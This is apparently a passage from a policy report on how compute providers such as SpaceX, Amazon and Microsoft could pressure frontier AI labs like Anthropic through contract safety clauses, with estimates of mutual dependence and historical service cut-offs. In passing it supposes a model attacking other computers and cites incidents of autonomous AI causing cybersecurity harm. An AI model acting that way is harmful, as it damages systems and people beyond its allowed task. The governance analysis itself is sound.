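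The companies' accounts of the deal's length also differ. SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May listed payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Eight days later, Musk denied that SpaceX had made a multi-year commitment. According to Reuters, he described a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. Reuters noted that the SpaceX filing did not mention a six-month lease.

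| Account (all 2026) | When either side may first give 90 days' notice | Stated end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX prospectus, 20 May | No waiting period stated | May 2029 |
| Musk's post, 28 May | After 180 days | Possibly after six months |
| SpaceX final prospectus, 12 June | After three months | May 2029 |
| Anthropic prospectus, 26 October | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another | 2029 |

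Musk may have meant that the arrangement would last at least 180 days. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which would match the June prospectus. Read literally, his post implies about 270 days. The difference mattered to investors as well as to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* puts six months of rent at no more than $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the figure for three years.

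By October the arrangement was larger and harder to leave. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and neither side could give notice until January 2027 under the first agreement or March 2027 under the second. The first could therefore end in April 2027 at the earliest, and the second between the end of May and the end of June, depending on the exact dates. On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, stating that the arrangement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

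Once the waiting periods end, SpaceX will hardly need a special right to reclaim the chips. It can end the contract on 90 days' notice for any reason, including safety, or threaten to do so unless Anthropic changes something. Until then, such a right would matter a great deal, because it might be SpaceX's only way out if Anthropic doesn't breach the contract. Nobody outside the companies has shown that the right exists during this period.

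SpaceX's 1 June letter to the SEC is unusually direct evidence of what leaving would cost a supplier. The company wrote that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers, because frontier computing was scarce, or use it for its own models, and that either side could leave without adverse contractual consequences. In the earlier formula's terms, it was claiming that both P, the profit given up, and B, the cost of breaking the contract, would be small. It had a reason to play them down, since it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the agreements.

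The amounts at stake have also grown since June. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg later identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Finding new customers for that much capacity at the same price may be harder than the letter implied.

### Safety or competition

Someone has to judge what counts as harm under a clause about harm to humanity. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of letting AI act autonomously. One company might see such an incident as harm to humanity, while the other might see it as a fault that engineers had repaired. SpaceX does not appear to have treated the incidents as a reason to leave, since it and Anthropic were still amending their agreements in October and expanded the arrangement.

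If the decision is Musk's, Anthropic can't easily predict it. In three months he went from calling the company "evil" to being impressed by it, and a week of conversations seems to have played a large part. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years. He said his doubt was more about Musk than about the wording of any provision.

SpaceX also has a commercial reason to want the chips back, since its Grok models compete with Claude. Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term because it might need the computing power later, and that the price could fall, stay the same or rise on renewal, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. If SpaceX gave notice in February 2027 and announced that Claude had become dangerous, an outsider couldn't tell from the notice whether SpaceX just wanted more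 chips for Grok.

Some evidence could distinguish the two motives. The safety explanation would be more believable if SpaceX had named the conduct it objected to months earlier and had offered to continue once Anthropic stopped. An offer to continue at a higher price would make that explanation less believable. SpaceX would also look inconsistent if it evicted Anthropic for something it tolerated from its own Grok team or from Google, which has rented capacity from it too, as Willison noted in a June update.

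If SpaceX used the chips to train Grok afterwards, that would fit a commercial motive without ruling out a concern about safety, since Musk could sincerely believe that Grok was the safer system. Leaving the chips idle would be stronger evidence of a concern about safety, because it would be expensive. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, did not think Musk would want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting unused.

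A provider's motive for withdrawing compute may make little difference to the lab at first, because it loses access to the chips either way. The motive matters more to investors or campaigners who want to use a provider to make AI safer. If they praise every withdrawal that a provider justifies on safety grounds, they give providers a respectable excuse for harming competitors and make labs more suspicious of genuine safety conditions.

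### What a workable clause would need

A better clause would start with a trigger that both sides can recognise, such as the lab breaking a promise about its conduct. The lab could promise, for example, that outside testers will examine any model trained with more than a stated number of operations before anyone outside the lab uses it, and that it will report serious safety incidents to a named person within three days. A broken promise is easier to judge than whether the lab "harms humanity", which the companies could argue about for years, and it can trigger the clause before the harm occurs.

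Egan and Heim argue that a compute threshold must change as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. A contract that runs to 2036 would therefore need a procedure for revising the number of operations it sets, and a fallback for when the parties disagree, such as letting an independent expert choose the number.

The promise should also cover the lab's models wherever it trains them. If it applied only to work on one provider's chips, the lab could move the untested model to another provider and keep renting the first provider's chips for everything else. This broader promise would be harder to check for the provider, which can see only into its own data centres.

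An independent assessor could solve part of that problem. The lab would give the assessor access to its code, test results and records from all its suppliers, and the assessor would tell the provider only whether the lab had kept its promise. A competitor would not see confidential details, and neither Musk nor Anthropic's managers would judge their own case. The two companies should name the assessor when they sign, because they are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute. They could share the cost and allow a dismissal only if both agree. Otherwise the lab might pay for a lenient assessor, or the provider might replace one who kept finding in the lab's favour.

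A notice period is harder to get right, because it protects the lab but also weakens the threat of a cut-off. In the earlier invented example, six months without half its computing power would cost the lab $3 billion, and it would comply if it put the chance of a cut-off above 10 per cent. If the contract gives it 90 days' notice and it starts looking for new capacity immediately, the gap shrinks to about three months and the loss to $1.5 billion. The lab would then comply only if it put the chance above 20 per cent.

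A contract could require long notice for termination but let the provider pause a single activity much faster. *From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes giving infrastructure companies legal duties that depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much it controls, and how much leverage it has over the customer. Targeted suspension is one of the possible measures. The proposal concerns state regulation, but two companies could use the same factors in a contract to decide how far the power to pause should go. A late incident report might lead to a formal warning, whereas strong evidence that a model was attacking other computers might justify stopping it within hours and asking the assessor to rule within two weeks.

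A targeted pause works only if the provider can control what stops. If a provider only took away a tenth of the chips, Anthropic could continue the disputed training run and cut other work in its shared pool instead. The clause would have to require the lab to stop that run on every supplier's chips and let the assessor confirm that it had stopped.

If the contract ends, the lab needs time to copy its models and data and to move its customers. Musk promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" without describing one. The night before the Anthropic announcement, his AI company told users of several Grok models that it would shut those models down in about two weeks. One developer complained that he had only just paid to move to one of them. An orderly wind-down would follow a timetable set in advance. For instance, the provider could stop new training at once and then reduce the capacity that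 serves the public in monthly steps.

The contract also has to settle whether the lab keeps paying for its chips during a pause. If it does, the provider has less to lose by pausing the lab and may do so too readily. If it doesn't, the provider loses money whenever it enforces the clause and may never use it. The lab could pay the rent into an account held by a third party, which would release the money to the provider if the assessor upheld the pause and return it to the lab if not.

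A similar rule could discourage a provider that competes with its customer from using safety as an excuse, by forbidding it to train its own models on chips reclaimed under the clause. A complete ban on reusing the chips would be too costly, because SpaceX would give up $18.6 billion if it left Anthropic's chips idle for six months, at $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX could rent them to unrelated companies, it would keep most of that income in a shortage but could not use a safety complaint to get more computing power for Grok. It could still gain from slowing Anthropic down, and once the waiting periods had passed, it could avoid the restriction by using its ordinary right to end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The restriction would therefore have to cover that right too, at least when SpaceX gave notice during a dispute about safety.

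## How far AI labs and compute providers depend on each other

Even a well-written safety clause works only if the compute provider can afford to enforce it and the lab needs the chips enough to comply. Anthropic's stock-market filings allow estimates of both for several of its suppliers. Less is known about OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus.

### What the labs have promised their suppliers

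Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because they come from different versions of the same document. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential draft seen by Reuters in September 2026 put spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. The filing of 2 November gave $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, and eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion. Some contracts also grew between the draft and the public prospectus, with the commitment to Microsoft rising from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion and the ceiling on spending with SpaceX from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

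About $213.8 billion of the November total may never be paid, because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae. Some payments also run as late as 2045, so a yearly rate is a better guide than the total to what Anthropic would lose next year if one supplier left.

| Supplier | Amount agreed | Term | Average per year |
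|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37.2 billion at full delivery |
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32.2 billion |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |

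The averages for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX figure is its full monthly charge multiplied by twelve, and the Broadcom figure is the total rent divided by five.

By this measure SpaceX is the largest supplier, with a little over a third of the five companies' combined yearly amount. Its true share could be lower, because the hyperscalers' figures are minimums that Anthropic may exceed. It could also be higher for a while. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered everything, which would be about half the bill if Anthropic's spending with other suppliers did not grow. That spending will grow, because the Microsoft contract started in November and more Broadcom chips arrive in 2027.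 A reasonable guess for SpaceX's share in early 2027 is between a third and a half.

SpaceX is also the supplier that can leave most easily, on 90 days' notice once the waiting periods end. The hyperscalers appear to have much less freedom to leave. Anthropic can end its contracts with them if the provider commits a serious breach, but no published term gives Google, Amazon or Microsoft a matching right. The Broadcom leases bind both sides unless one defaults, according to CNA.

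OpenAI's contracts are less well documented but similar in size. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services, and Amazon announced a seven-year contract worth $38 billion the following month. In September 2025, the press reported that OpenAI's contract with Oracle, an older software company that now builds data centres for AI, was worth $300 billion over about five years. OpenAI had also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a neocloud. Most of OpenAI's 2025 computing budget went to Microsoft, but under these contracts it would depend on several suppliers at once.

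Large compute commitments make a lab less willing to slow down. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers on a fixed schedule, while most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use and can often leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

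In the earlier formula, this raises C, the cost of complying, for any demand that would delay a model. Anthropic could afford a delay of a few months because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A demand that held back its growth for several years would be much harder to accept.

### Suppliers that also sell Claude

Sales through cloud companies grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which estimated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales. The cloud companies were also responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025.

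Amazon or Google could hurt Anthropic without withdrawing any chips, by promoting their own models to the same customers or passing on payments late. Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". The warning is weak evidence that any supplier has done this, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

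A cloud company that sells Claude also has more to lose by cutting Anthropic off. Businesses that use Claude through an Amazon account are also Amazon's customers, and they would blame Amazon if the service got worse. A cut-off would also put the cloud company's sales fees at risk. Anthropic paid its sales partners, including the cloud companies, $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

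### What a provider would lose

Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion of future revenue that Amazon's cloud business had under contract at the end of September. Losing that commitment would hurt Amazon, but the company would survive. SpaceX is more exposed, since it gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily work out the equivalent share for Google, because the suppliers' filings that capefearadvisors reviewed in July showed the Google contract only as part of a total for the whole cloud business.

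OpenAI's suppliers were more dependent on a single lab, at least in the figures they published around the start of 2026. Microsoft told investors in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers. OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract with Oracle would be more than half of the $523 billion that Oracle had under contract in December 2025. CoreWeave relied instead on another cloud company, Microsoft, for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. New contracts will have changed these shares since. But a company that has promised its investors this much revenue from one lab will find it very hard to threaten that lab convincingly, and Oracle has also borrowed heavily to build the data centres.

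Ownership ties some providers to AI labs even more strongly. Amazon holds about 9 per cent of Anthropic. It also holds loans that it could convert into roughly another 11 per cent, but an agreement limits its stake to 12 per cent unless Amazon waives the limit. Google holds at least 6.6 per cent. At the price Anthropic set for its share sale, each stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

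If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power and Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose at least $10 billion on its stake. That is nearly as much as the average annual revenue from its contract with Anthropic, and only part of that revenue is profit. The investment may therefore deter Amazon from a cut-off more than the contract does.

The same stake also gives Amazon a reason to care about safety, because a serious accident at the lab would reduce the stake's value. If Amazon believed that outside tests would reduce the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and that the disaster would halve the value of its stake, the tests would be worth about $1 billion to it. That would justify asking for the tests, and perhaps paying for them, but not a cut-off that cost ten times as much. Providers that own part of a lab are therefore more likely to persuade it privately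 than to withdraw.

Amazon and Google could also withhold money they have conditionally committed but not yet invested, up to $15 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from Google. This threat is weak at present because Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement even before it increased the price of its shares, according to Observer.

That placement spread ownership further among the suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that Microsoft had already promised to invest up to $5 billion in November 2025, alongside Anthropic's original $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud. If one supplier cut Anthropic off, the others' investments would lose value, giving them a reason to help replace the lost supply.

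Broadcom has the most direct interest in keeping Anthropic supplied. It has guaranteed part of a $63 billion financing deal in which a new company buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion. If another supplier's withdrawal left Anthropic unable to pay, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion.

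A provider's loss when an AI lab leaves also depends on what it can then do with the chips. Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that both companies had been in talks to rent the West Virginia building that the neocloud Nscale eventually let to Anthropic. If Nscale lost Anthropic, it would already know of two other possible tenants. Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to rent out than Nvidia's because fewer companies have software for them. Google can use them for its own models, but Broadcom would have to find another tenant or a buyer.

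### How quickly a lab could replace a supplier

Anthropic usually reserves most of its computing power 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When a contract is for a building that does not exist yet, the computing power can take about as long to arrive. For example, Anthropic had agreed by August 2026 to rent an Nscale building that should open in 2027.

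A lab can get chips sooner if another company has already built a data centre and is willing to share it. SpaceX and Anthropic announced their first agreement in May 2026, and by the third quarter Anthropic was SpaceX's largest known customer. But few companies have that much spare capacity. IDC (2026), a market research firm, concluded in its analysis of the agreement that the wider market for Nvidia capacity still did not fully meet the needs of the largest labs.

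Anthropic can also buy computing power for short periods. It bought $5 billion worth after demand exceeded what it had reserved, and told investors that this capacity currently costs significantly more than its long contracts. The same sum would pay SpaceX's full monthly charge for about seven weeks, but it would buy fewer chips at short-term prices. The short-term market could therefore replace some of SpaceX's capacity, but probably not all of it.

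Moving to a different type of chip adds to the delay, because developers write the most heavily used parts of a model's software to suit a particular chip's memory and the way it exchanges data with other chips. The same program may run slowly on another type, or not at all, until engineers rewrite it and check that the model still gives correct results. A training run also needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so a lab can't replace one large site with spare capacity at twenty small ones.

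Anthropic has already done much of this work for its task-sharing software, which covers chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and is partly meant to reduce its dependence on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A lab that had only used Nvidia chips would need longer to move to TPUs. Even so, Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make it use computing power less efficiently. Money would be a smaller problem than time, because Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had most of it, according to the newsletter thezvi.

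These facts allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose if SpaceX stopped supplying it. Suppose SpaceX provides between a third and a half of Anthropic's computing power and gives 90 days' notice. Suppose also that Anthropic replaces half of that by the end of the notice period, through short-term purchases and extra chips from its other suppliers, and the rest 12 to 18 months after the notice. Anthropic would then be short by a sixth to a quarter of its supply for 9 to 15 months, a total loss equal to 1.5 to 3.75 months of its entire supply. The least certain figure is how much Anthropic could replace in the first 90 days. If it replaced three-quarters instead of half, the loss would be half as large.

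### Why scarcity strengthens providers

The stakes and contracts described above make a cut-off less likely. But a chip shortage strengthens the provider's position, because the lab takes longer to replace the capacity it loses and the provider finds new customers sooner. Even a lab with half a dozen suppliers is vulnerable to a threat if none of the others has chips to spare, and in 2026 several of those suppliers were looking for more capacity themselves.

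Even a partial cut-off would set back Anthropic's research. In the first half of 2026 the company earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power for its customers, so it would take chips away from research before reducing service to them. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing. If Anthropic lost a third of its supply and took the whole loss from these uses, the computing available for them would fall by about half.

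A cut-off could slow Anthropic's development of new models for several months, even if the company refused every demand that came with it. That matters to anyone who wants such a slowdown, but the effect on AI development as a whole might be much smaller, because the chips would go to someone else. If SpaceX used them to train Grok, for example, development would speed up at another frontier lab.

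Scarcity helps SpaceX more than it helps the hyperscalers, which have already promised Anthropic much of the capacity it needs. The hyperscalers have more influence through capacity they have not yet promised, or have promised but not yet delivered. Microsoft would risk losing business if it delivered late on purpose, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic could also easily mistake a deliberate delay for an ordinary one. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. If Anthropic thought its own delivery was late for the same reason, it would see no need to change its conduct.

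The suppliers' advantage may not last. AMD is due to deliver its first chips to Anthropic in 2027, and Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. If suppliers build what they have promised and demand grows more slowly than they expect, they will have to compete for customers, and a supplier's threat to drop a lab will be much weaker. But the shortage could continue for years if demand keeps pace with construction.

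### Labs that supply themselves

SpaceX stated in its prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity to provide compute for our own AI models" as well as for its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Like Google and Meta, SpaceX can train models in its own data centres, so pressure over that computing power has to go through the chip makers, lenders and electricity companies that supply those data centres.

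Chip makers are the hardest of these to replace. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and Anthropic told investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. TSMC could therefore turn down an order and lose little money, because it could sell the same production to someone else. But it sells to the companies that design chips, so it would have trouble singling out one lab. If it refused to make TPUs, for instance, it would hurt Anthropic as well as Google. Nvidia could single out Meta by refusing to sell to it, but this would only slow Meta's expansion, because the chips Meta already has would keep working.

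Electricity companies have less influence over AI labs than data centres' dependence on power suggests. In the United States, regulated utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their area, and they could not lawfully disconnect a lab over objections to its safety testing. They have more influence before a site opens, when a developer is waiting for a connection, but developers can shorten the wait by generating their own power. In November the Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators for Anthropic, although Reuters could not verify it, according to Observer.

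Lenders have influence only over companies that need to borrow. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and can pay for much of their construction out of income, so a bank that refused them a loan might barely delay their building.

SpaceX is easier to pressure than Google or Meta in one respect, because it depends on a customer, Anthropic, that could apply the pressure. Anthropic can also end the contract with 90 days' notice once the waiting periods are over, and it could make staying conditional on SpaceX letting outside testers examine Grok. If SpaceX refused, it would risk about a third of its revenue, but Anthropic would risk at least as large a share of its computing power. In a shortage, SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic as a tenant sooner than Anthropic could replace the Colossus data center.

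## Cases in which a service was cut off under pressure

No compute provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab over safety. The closest evidence comes from cloud and payment companies that stopped serving other customers after politicians, employees or journalists objected. In the one related case involving a frontier lab, the US government excluded Anthropic from military work in 2026, and Anthropic's cloud suppliers had to decide how far to distance themselves from the company.

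### WikiLeaks, 2010

At the end of November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 leaked American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so WikiLeaks moved the site from its Swedish host to Amazon's servers, which could withstand the attack. Amazon removed the site after a couple of days. According to early reports cited in CRN's *Amazon*, the office of Senator Joe Lieberman had asked Amazon to cut ties with WikiLeaks.

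In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon denied that it had dropped WikiLeaks because of a government inquiry. Its two main reasons, both based on its terms of service, were that WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and was putting people in danger. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks could not credibly have redacted so many documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (2010). WikiLeaks disputed Amazon's account, as AFP reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

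Amazon's first reason was weak, because documents written by the US government generally have no copyright in the United States. The second was more serious, although WikiLeaks had released only a small part of the collection by then. The senator's request may have mattered, given the timing, but Amazon may also have decided on its own once the site was in the news. Either way, an official had asked for the withdrawal, so the case is weak evidence about purely private pressure.

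The cut-off got Amazon out of the controversy but barely affected WikiLeaks, which went on publishing the cables. By 1 December the site appeared to be back with its Swedish host, Bahnhof, according to eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* (2010).

Payment companies did far more damage. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. PayPal pointed to a letter in which the US State Department had called the group's activities illegal, so official pressure played a part here too. In October 2011 WikiLeaks claimed that the block had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. WikiLeaks had a reason to overstate the loss because it was appealing for donations, but it did suspend publishing.

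WikiLeaks could replace Amazon easily because many companies host websites, but it could not replace Visa and Mastercard as easily because most of its donors' cards belonged to one of those two networks. It turned to bitcoin and other routes, and resumed publishing within months. Even the most effective withdrawal in this case caused only a pause, and did not persuade WikiLeaks to change what it published. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court found that a local payment company had broken its contract and ordered it to start processing donations again.

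### Parler, 2021

Parler was a social network popular with conservatives that removed as few posts as it could. It had a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, from June 2018. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out this timetable and both sides' arguments.

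AWS said it cut off Parler because Parler had failed to control violent posts. It told the court that it had raised the problem repeatedly over several weeks, and Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler claimed that during those weeks AWS had seemed willing to cooperate and had even wanted to expand the contract. If both accounts are right, AWS knew about the posts but kept Parler as a customer until the riot made them a public scandal. A group of Amazon employees publicly called for the company to drop Parler on the day of the notice, but nothing public shows whether they influenced the decision.

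Parler asked the court to make AWS restore the service. It relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to correct a serious breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer. AWS could suspend any customer that broke the agreement, which included its acceptable-use policy. That policy banned content that was "otherwise objectionable", and Parler did not deny that some posts broke it. On 21 January the judge refused Parler's request and found almost no evidence for its claim that AWS had acted to help Twitter, a larger competitor.

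A frontier lab's supplier would have trouble cutting off service as quickly as AWS cut off Parler, since no published term of the large cloud companies' contracts with Anthropic gives them the right AWS used.

Parler told the court that the suspension threatened it with "extinction". *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that when the judge ruled, Parler had only a bare-bones web page, run through a Russian-owned service. It returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the cut-off. That is a long time for a social network whose users are deciding whether to leave, so the suspension hurt Parler much more than Amazon's withdrawal had hurt WikiLeaks.

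Apple had more effect on Parler's conduct than Amazon did. Parler could rent servers elsewhere, but it had no other official way to put an app on an iPhone. Apple and Google removed the Parler app from their stores in the same few days, and Apple said Parler could return if it improved its moderation. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to hide more hateful posts from iPhone users. The change was narrow, though, because people could still read many of the hidden posts on Parler's website.

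### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

Of these cases, Microsoft's restriction of services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, most resembles the problem a compute provider would face with a lab. Microsoft could see how much the unit used its services but not what it used them for, and the unit was a large and politically important customer.

Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a worker-led campaign group (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service), wanted the company to end all ties with the military. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its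 software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

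Microsoft said it never looked at the ministry's data during the review. It examined its own financial records, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. A compute provider might investigate a lab in a similar way. The provider's billing records would show the size of a training run, and a journalist or an employee of the lab might reveal that the lab had skipped a promised safety test.

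Staff protests at Microsoft led to the first review but not to a cut-off. The company restricted the services only after journalists published a specific allegation that it could check against its records and that, if true, described a clear breach of its rules. The protests may still have mattered, because without them Microsoft could have found the report easier to ignore.

Legal risk may also have played a part. The data was in the European Union, which has strict privacy laws, and Microsoft was worried about legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these pressures contributed.

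Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, according to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's own report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, but AWS did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the account is right, the unit had secured its archive more than a month before Microsoft acted. The long investigation made Microsoft's decision fairer and better supported, but it also gave the unit time to leave.

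The campaigners received much less than they had asked for. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported one campaigner's complaint that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit". The defence ministry was still a customer in June 2026, when Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft promised closer checks before signing national-security contracts and set up a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Globes reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. The campaign therefore had some success in changing Microsoft, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance.

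Microsoft may have lost business because of its Unit 8200 decision. By May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to estimates cited by Globes. But Israel had chosen those two companies for the Nimbus government cloud contract in 2021, and ministries were already moving to them. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* lists the loss of that contract and the damage the decision did to Microsoft's image as separate setbacks. It is therefore hard to say how much revenue the decision itself cost.

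The Nimbus contract also shows how a customer can prepare for this kind of pressure. Leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, which The Wire described in a reprint from +972 Magazine, indicate that Amazon and Google accepted unusual controls in the $1.2 billion deal, including one that bars them from restricting how Israel uses their services. Israel had therefore made it difficult for these suppliers to do what Microsoft did four years later. A frontier lab that expects similar pressure could ask for the same protection, and a supplier that badly wants the business might agree.

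### Civitai and the card companies, 2025

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. Some users made models that imitated real people, and others used these to produce sexual images without those people's consent. In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on explicit material, saying the companies that processed its card payments required it. Its card processor stopped serving the site in May anyway. Civitai said the processor did not want to serve a site that allowed explicit AI images, even legal ones.

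Civitai then banned models and images that depicted real people. It told users that it needed the ban to continue talks with specialist payment companies that might replace its previous processor. It is unusual for a target to change its conduct after a supplier has already left, but Civitai did so because the possible replacements wanted the same thing. Competing payment processors all depend on Visa and Mastercard, whose rules apply to every processor that handles their cards. Cloud companies have no equivalent body above them that could require each new provider to hold a lab to the same safety condition.

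In the same month, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. Civitai mentioned both new laws and payments when it announced the ban, so it might eventually have restricted such images without pressure from processors. But the law did not require it to ban harmless images of real people, and its stated need for new payment companies better explains that broader rule.

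Many of the models remained available after Civitai banned them, because users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Most of what outsiders know about the processors' demands comes from Civitai, which had a reason to blame somebody else for a rule that its users disliked.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Defense Department did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally found the company to be a supply-chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The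 department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

These were formal government acts, not informal pressure, but they could have led suppliers to do more than the law required. In his announcement on 27 February, Hegseth claimed that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all do business with the military, might have stopped selling Claude or supplying Anthropic with computing power if they had treated this claim as binding or wanted to please the government.

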